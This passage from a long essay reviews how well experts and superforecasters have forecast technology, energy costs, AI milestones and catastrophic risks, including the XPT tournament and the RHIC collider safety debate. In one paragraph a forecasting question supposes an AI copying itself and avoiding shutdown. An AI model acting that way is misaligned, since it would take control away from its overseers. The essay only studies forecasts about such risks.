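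Two defensible ways of combining the same assessors' opinions could also produce different hit rates. Albright averaged the ratings of eight judges. If six had rated an innovation "okay" and two "not yet", the average would have fallen just short of "okay", and Albright would have counted the forecast as inaccurate, even though three quarters of the judges thought it had come true. When Kott and Perconti's assessors disagreed, they instead chose the prevailing view, giving special consideration to those who knew the field best.

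Kott and Perconti also reported success rates under two looser standards. 81% of the forecasts succeeded if a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, and 89% did if a forecast only had to point to a promising line of research that people were still pursuing. The second standard could count a prediction of working fusion power stations by 2020 as a success, because researchers are still pursuing fusion.

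People seldom choose past forecasts at random. In 2014, newspapers celebrated how well Isaac Asimov had described that year 50 years earlier, but they had no reason to mark the anniversary of a bad forecast by somebody less famous. Kott and Perconti searched systematically, which is much better, but they left out statements too vague to assess, so a fair comparison with today's forecasts would leave out vague ones too. They also didn't look for important technologies that none of the five sources had foreseen. They call this limitation profound, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected. A forecaster who correctly predicts drones and nothing else has a perfect hit rate, even if she fails to foresee many other inventions.

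Even a fair hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right by predicting that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. In the mental-health study, researchers predicted in 1981 that nine developments would happen and nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would average nine correct and would get 13 or more only about 5% of the time. So the researchers probably knew something, unless most of the developments were easy to predict. Only a poll of ordinary people in 1981 could have shown whether they were.

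The most serious omission is how confident the forecasters were. Forecasters who are right 76% of the time are well calibrated if they claimed to be about 75% sure, but overconfident if they claimed to be 95% sure. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring, so that "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". A cautious forecaster therefore got full credit when the technology appeared and a full penalty when it didn't, regardless of how much confidence she had expressed.

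Muehlhauser was writing for Open Philanthropy, one of ESPAI's funders, which wanted to know how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. He found some studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Apparently, the people who ran or paid for even the best-known forecasting exercises had not checked the results. Forecasters have little reason to work hard at their answers if they don't expect anyone to check them. Muehlhauser said only that Open Philanthropy would keep recording its own probabilities so that it could score them later.

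His doubts apply mainly to the overall hit rates. Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy because the same judges applied the same rules throughout. In two of the studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the rest. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed had an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that mainly handle information, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as guns and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extend the trend.

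This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, which runs on the same steadily improving hardware. But the forecasts in some categories may also have been more ambitious than in others. Human hibernation was much further from what was possible in 1967 than home satellite broadcasting, which was a small step beyond what engineers could already do.

Specialist knowledge may matter less than one would expect. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise had at best a weak connection with accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject had none. Tetlock found something similar for political forecasts. However, Wise studied published forecasts, and people with sober expectations for the next forty years may not have thought them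 worth publishing.

### Energy costs

Energy researchers have better evidence because they often ask experts for a range of possible costs and the probability that the true cost will fall inside it. Costs can be measured, so people have much less to argue about when they check the forecasts later. If experts are 80% sure of their ranges, one outcome in five should fall outside them.

Outcomes fall outside experts' stated ranges more often than they should. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts of cost and performance to be inaccurate and often seriously overconfident. For anyone planning around the worst case, the overconfidence is more dangerous than the inaccuracy.

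In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested how well experts and simple formulas predicted the costs of six energy technologies. They used forecasts that researchers had collected from experts in earlier years, and calculated what the formulas would have predicted at various past dates. They then compared both sets of forecasts with costs in 2019.

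One formula, Wright's law, relates cost to how much of a technology people have installed or produced. If *C*₀ is the cost when the cumulative total is *X*₀, then the cost at a later total *X* is

*C* = *C*₀ × (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how fast costs fall with experience. Suppose each doubling of the total cuts the cost of a solar panel by 20%. After five doublings, a panel costs 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it did at first. The other formula, a generalised form of Moore's law, ignores production and assumes that the cost falls by a steady percentage each year. At 10% a year, a technology costs about 35% of its original price after ten years. Neither formula contains any engineering. To make a probabilistic forecast, a modeller also uses the past ups and downs of the cost to estimate how far it might stray from the trend.

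Meng and colleagues found that the formulas' ranges captured actual 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the formulas' middle estimates were closer. For 2030 costs, the experts tended to give narrower ranges than the formulas, which expressed more confidence even though their forecasts for 2019 had been less accurate.

For almost every technology, the experts and the models both underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither method allowed for. For example, a government that subsidises solar panels creates demand that lets manufacturers build larger factories and cut costs. An engineer asked in 2010 to forecast the 2019 price of solar panels would have had to predict German and Chinese government decisions as well as improvements in silicon technology.

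Wind power costs also fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than specialists had predicted. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind specialists in both years. In the second survey, published as *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the specialists expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what they had predicted in 2015. They lowered their forecasts only after costs had fallen. Averaging more specialists' opinions in 2015 would not have helped, because nearly all of them had erred in the same direction.

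The bias seems to have persisted. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data compilation for energy modelers, cites recent studies showing that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Specialists can still help forecast the cost of a technology that nobody has built yet. Wright's law can't be applied directly to such a technology because there is no data on how its costs have fallen so far. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues devised in 2024 for this problem. They asked specialists how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, rather than asking for costs, which specialists estimate badly. They chose these questions because simple, standardised products such as solar panels tend to become cheaper faster than complicated,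 made-to-order ones. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

In that method, specialists describe the technology and the forecast comes from historical data. It would suit someone who trusts AI researchers on technical matters but doubts their probability estimates. However, the method needs historical data, which exist for the cost of power plants and not for human extinction. A researcher could rate how difficult an AI system is to supervise, but nobody could look up how often systems with that rating had caused extinction.

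### Forecasts about AI

Most published predictions about AI have been about when machines will reach human-level intelligence. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions that gave dates, going back to the 1950s. The experts' dates were hard to tell apart from those of journalists, writers and other laypeople. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest people but late enough that the forecaster would probably have retired before the prediction could be checked.

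Their analysis tests whether experts agree with each other and differ from other people, not whether their predictions are accurate. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, and experts might resemble laypeople because laypeople had been reading the experts. Still, if experts had special insight into the timing, their predictions would probably cluster around a different date from everyone else's, and they didn't.

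*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states that people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have no resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. ESPAI's questions about particular tasks partly fill this gap. Respondents estimate when each task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The table lists four tasks from the 2016 round. The forecast dates are the years by which researchers collectively gave each task an even chance of being feasible.

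| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | about 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on an advanced US history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | about 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, where the best student got 90 |
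| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop assistant | about 2022 | No robot could do it by then |

The researchers' forecasts were almost exactly right for poker, about three years too late for essays and about 25 years too late for the Putnam. The achievements don't exactly match the tasks in the forecasts. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the mathematics system, tested it on a past Putnam paper using far more computation than a student could do during the exam. But these differences could not account for a 25-year error.

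On laundry, the researchers erred in the opposite direction, expecting success too early. In 2023, after the date they had predicted, ESPAI's respondents still placed the task in the future, though they gave it at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Such cases are important to include because looking only at successes would suggest that AI researchers always underestimate progress. A list of milestones reached by 2026 leaves out those still to be reached, so it will contain many that came earlier than researchers expected and few that came much later.

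Even a 25-year error doesn't prove that researchers were badly calibrated. They gave the date by which they thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached, so about half should arrive early. To judge calibration, AI Impacts would have to decide when each task in the 2016 survey became feasible and check how likely respondents had thought that was by then. This result alone would reflect badly on the researchers if they had put the chance of a Putnam-winning machine by 2025 at 1%, but much less so if they had put it at 20%.

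Forecasts from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) are awkward to check against outcomes because of how the survey defines feasibility. A task counts as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, even if nobody has done so. The task may therefore have become feasible before the first demonstration. The survey also kept asking about every task from 2016, whether or not the organisers thought machines could already do it. The organisers fit gamma curves to the answers, and these curves give no probability to past dates, so the combined forecast for a task that has already been achieved still falls in the future.

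The 2022 round closed in early August, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its respondents don't seem to have expected progress to speed up. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 round and found that 15 had moved later. Some of that is reasonable, since robots had been expected to fold laundry by 2022 and still couldn't, so that forecast had to change. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks, and the average date became one year earlier.

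The AI researchers, like the wind specialists, revised their forecasts after the technology had surprised them. A recent survey is therefore a better guide than an old one, but even a recent survey may lag behind events when the technology is changing quickly.

### From dates and costs to the chance of harm

Specialists have underestimated how fast solar panels get cheaper and how soon machines can win mathematics contests, but it doesn't follow that the researchers' estimates of extinction risk are too low. Forecasting when a technology will arrive differs from forecasting what it will do to people.

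Suppose a researcher thinks advanced AI would have a 10% chance of causing human extinction, whenever it arrived. If she gives it a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, her estimate of the extinction risk from it in that period can't be more than 2%. If the record of forecasts that predicted technology too late persuades her to raise the chance of arrival to 60%, the limit triples to 6%. The general version of ESPAI's question has no deadline. If she is 90% sure that advanced AI will arrive eventually, her answer to that version is 9% both before and after she revises her forecast of the date.

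Past errors about dates are therefore a good reason to reconsider forecasts with short deadlines, such as Hubinger's ten years. They matter to the general question only if the date affects the danger. It might, since an earlier arrival would leave less time to learn how to control the systems. But how much difference that time would make depends on safety research and politics, and it can't be estimated from the record on solar prices or chess-like milestones.

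Forecasters also seem to be worse at predicting a technology's consequences than the technology itself. Wise found a significant difference between the two in predictions made from 1890 to 1940. Consequences are harder to predict because they depend on how people behave. An engineer in 1900 could have predicted cheap cars by extending a trend in manufacturing, but to foresee suburbs, drive-in cinemas and a million road deaths a year, she would have had to guess what millions of people would do once they could afford to drive. An estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction is a prediction about consequences, and it depends on behaviour at least as much as the growth of suburbs did.

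Gordon and Helmer's panels made one long-range forecast of a catastrophe. In January 1964, the panel on preventing war put the chance of another major war at 10% within ten years. For a war within 25 years, the study's summary gives a median of 25%, but a later passage gives 20%. The panel evidently meant a world war, since the study elsewhere calls the same danger a third world war. No world war occurred in either period.

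The absence of a world war hardly helps anyone judge the panel, because a single outcome reveals little about the accuracy of any forecast of catastrophe. Suppose an observer in 1964 found two estimates of the chance of a world war within 25 years equally believable: the panel's 20% and a sceptic's 2%. After 25 years without one, her confidence in the sceptic should have risen only from 50% to about 55%.

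The panel's forecast also depended on what governments did next. Its members proposed 42 measures for preventing war, including arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and thought the chance of war would fall substantially if governments vigorously pursued the ones they favoured. In the following decades the two countries signed several such agreements. The panel may have exaggerated the danger, or it may have been right about both the danger and the remedy, or the world may have been lucky. Gordon and Helmer listed self-defeating prophecies among the possible objections to their method. This problem affects warnings of catastrophe more than forecasts of solar panel prices, because people who hear a warning may act to prevent the catastrophe.

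## Whether short-run forecasting skill says anything about long-run risk

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but tournament organisers can ask the same people questions that close within a few years, find out who forecasts those well, and see what the accurate forecasters think about the long run. This was one aim of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that indicate how the long run will go are hard to find.

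### How the XPT worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two counts are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

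Participants worked through four stages. They made forecasts individually, then revised them in teams, where they read one another's reasons and argued in written comments. Each team also summarized the main arguments on every side. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants could also earn money by persuading those who disagreed with them.

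The institute used a method called reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. Suppose a participant puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and predicts a median of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would score fairly well regardless of how accurate her own 2% is.

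Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, and is meant to reward those who understand the other side's reasoning. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who are good at this also forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already have known each other's opinions.

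The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of the danger. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But people often assume that others think roughly as they do, and someone who does so will come closer to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% if her own estimate is 0.1% than if it is 10%. The result therefore doesn't establish that better judges are less worried. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the risk.

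### What the two groups predicted

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The table has the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

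| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for nuclear war. AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by nuclear war, a comment on the announcement gives 0.55% for the nuclear specialists and 0.074% for the superforecasters, a ratio of more than seven. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the gap over AI may therefore come from a general difference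 in how people judge catastrophes and have little to do with what they know about AI.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. Another commenter reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

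The groups gave different probabilities but would have spent money in similar ways. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when they divided an imaginary $50 billion after the tournament, starting from a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that both groups might be wrong, but that people need some reference set of probabilities to argue usefully about policy.

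### Why months of debate changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence impartially. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when decades will pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them.

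Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the discussion under the announcement. One had needed 90 minutes for a single first forecast about pandemics. By the time teammates replied, often more than a week later, he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. He knew most of his team of about a dozen people only by anonymous usernames. Another doubted he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. These obstacles could explain part of the deadlock, and the institute soon ran a smaller project that removed several of them.

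### Scoring the questions that have closed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

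However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both.

On AI, the two groups were not equal. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on four measures.

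| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on both subjects, so they were less accurate on AI and more accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The overall tie between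 the groups therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a set with more AI benchmarks would probably have favoured the experts.

The four AI results are a good reason to prefer the experts' view to the superforecasters' on the speed of AI progress. Each outcome was between two and four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent, and they all depended on rapid improvement in the same kind of system. If they count as a single result, a reader who began with no preference between the groups should now be between 67% and 80% confident in the experts.

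Skill at short-run forecasting doesn't settle whom to believe about extinction. Across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. One commenter on the announcement points out that some forecasting groups with especially strong recent records, such as Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He concedes that he has very few examples and that such groups influence one another.

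More short-run questions might not help, because people who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The original report, as quoted in another comment, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least worried participants on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expected much the same events by 2025, we can't use those events to tell which side is right about 2100.

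The next large group of questions closes in 2030, and experts and superforecasters disagree more sharply on a few of them. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress.

### Forecasts over 25 years

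Tetlock's older research offers a longer but much smaller record. Alongside the work behind his 2005 book, he asked a few people for forecasts 25 years ahead, which could not be fully checked until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries and groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions break away. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, and only 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine people who had written about border disputes or secession. Participants had about a minute for each country.

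The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the well-educated generalists. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change. Tetlock and his co-authors had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that made their own field important, but when the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

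Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance. As the forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy on these questions also fell two and a half times as fast.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear proliferation differs from the science behind border changes. A country that wants a bomb needs a weapons programme, and specialists can ask whether it has one, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. Nobody has an equally short list of signs that a border will move. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

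The study is a direct counterexample to the idea that specialist knowledge is useless beyond a few years, although the researchers admit that the questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Such knowledge seems to help when the outcome depends on a few conditions that specialists already watch. Whether a laboratory can build a more capable AI system may be that kind of question, but how governments and the public will respond to it looks more like a question about borders.

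The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which lets us ask whether skill at forecasting one subject carries over to forecasting a catastrophe. The average estimates were as follows.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

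The specialists were more accurate about which countries would get nuclear weapons, and they were less worried about nuclear war over the first 25 years. But their estimate for the full century was almost the same as everyone else's, so their greater accuracy gives a reader no reason to change her own estimate for 2097.

Part of this agreement comes from arithmetic that the other forecasters got wrong. If the risk stays constant, a probability *p* over 25 years becomes

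1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

over a hundred. The specialists' 11% becomes 37%, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% becomes 55%, well above their 42%. Had both groups combined the risk consistently, they would have disagreed about the century as well, and the group with the better record would have been the less worried one.

That record reflects only one way history could have gone. No nuclear war occurred, so low forecasts of war scored well. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on those questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Superforecasters would likewise score worse if AI caused a catastrophe, and nobody can tell from their present scores whether they have judged such events well or been lucky.

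### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

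Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The conditions were better than in the XPT, but they produced only slightly more agreement.

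The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their views most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a demonstration seriously. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one. For a typical pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

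An example from the institute shows how little even a good question can narrow the disagreement. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Any other result would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise his estimate to 3.4%. Without that result, it would fall to 0.4%. Even if each got the result that moved them towards the other, their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost two. They would probably need different results to get that close, because the worried group mostly chose questions about making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics mostly chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

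In a later study by the institute, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 more questions that might be informative about the danger.

Progress on most AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak questions for both sides, because the two sides already agreed about where the technology was going. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow: the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a date of 2045, while the sceptics' date was 2450.

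The two groups' median estimates were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a drastic fall in human well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast things would go wrong. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

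### Whether faster progress means more danger

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they expect the world to change slowly, that expectation may also have led them to underestimate the danger. The best current evidence on how much this matters comes from LEAP, the institute's regular survey. Recent waves covered robotics, the economy, geopolitics, AI research and the timing of advanced AI, and the ninth, in May and June 2026, covered major risks.

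The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in that wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe (as the XPT defined it) by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are close to the unconditional forecasts that the XPT's superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%) gave in 2022. The similarity may be a coincidence, since different people answered, but it suggests that expectations about the speed of progress could explain a good deal of the disagreement over catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

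The institute has also found that LEAP's median expert underestimated AI progress, so someone who relies on the panel has reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than its members do. Suppose for simplicity that only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible. A reader who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely gets a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she triples the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk rises to 6.8%, slightly less than double.

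A survey of the XPT's superforecasters after the tournament provides similar evidence. Those who replied gave a median probability of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, more than four times their earlier forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Experts' forecast rose from 2% to 6%. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not require AI to cause the extinction. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming AGI.

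The strongest reason against a large revision is that most of the sceptics in the 22-person project already expected very capable AI this century. A sceptic who moves from 90% to certainty on that point can raise her estimate of the resulting danger by only about a ninth. An olympiad medal is also evidence about what a system can do, while the sceptics mainly doubted that such systems would acquire dangerous goals or could kill everyone. Earlier arrival would still justify some increase, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which things could go wrong.

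Fast progress can also make people take precautions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. LEAP's forecasters disagreed in their written reasons about whether smaller disasters would bring protective laws in time. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them.

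Superforecasters also think serious harm from AI is likely. They gave LEAP's smaller disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050) a 70% chance, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. They disagree with the experts mainly about whether such harm could escalate until it ended humanity, and faster progress on mathematics tests is little evidence about that.

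A reader who had adopted the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI should still raise it. If she became certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 and applied the same increase as they did, she would reach about 1.7%, or less if the wording of the later question inflated that increase. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would need to change her mind about what AI systems will do once they exist, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

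## How expert judgement fared on earlier risks that could not be tested

Physicists, engineers and biologists were judging dangers they couldn't safely test decades before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction. Some of their forecasts later proved wrong by a measurable amount, and critics found flaws in the reasoning behind others. These cases resemble the question of extinction more closely than forecasts of solar prices or mathematics scores do.

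### Brookhaven's collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some readers of Scientific American feared that it would create a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek reassured them, then mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical speck of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb atomic nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

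Wilczek thought this implausible, but the laboratory's director asked him and three other physicists to examine it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A disaster could happen only if strange matter was stable in bulk and the collider could make tiny lumps of it that were negatively charged and lasted long enough. Specialists considered each of these conditions unlikely.

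The panel also pointed to cosmic rays, particles that have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Iron nuclei have hit iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of Brookhaven's older accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, but they would involve heavier nuclei and higher energies, so the panel had to extrapolate.

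Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates flies off at high speed and probably breaks up. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

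Their argument also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues noted that strangelets lasting just over a ten-millionth of a second would decay before they reached a star, but might last long enough to do harm on Earth. Each group had now described a case that the other's evidence didn't rule out. Jaffe and colleagues added, reasonably, that these gaps didn't make a disaster any more likely.

### Kent's objection to the risk bounds

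The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought the danger small or non-existent, but objected to how both groups described their results. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) stresses that they had calculated bounds, not estimates. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out, and the true risk could be zero. He judges whether a bound is reassuring by asking whether people would accept the experiment if the risk were really that high. The table shows the bounds for a ten-year run multiplied by a world population of six billion, as in Kent's paper.

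| Evidence | Largest risk not ruled out | Expected deaths at that risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernova rate, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
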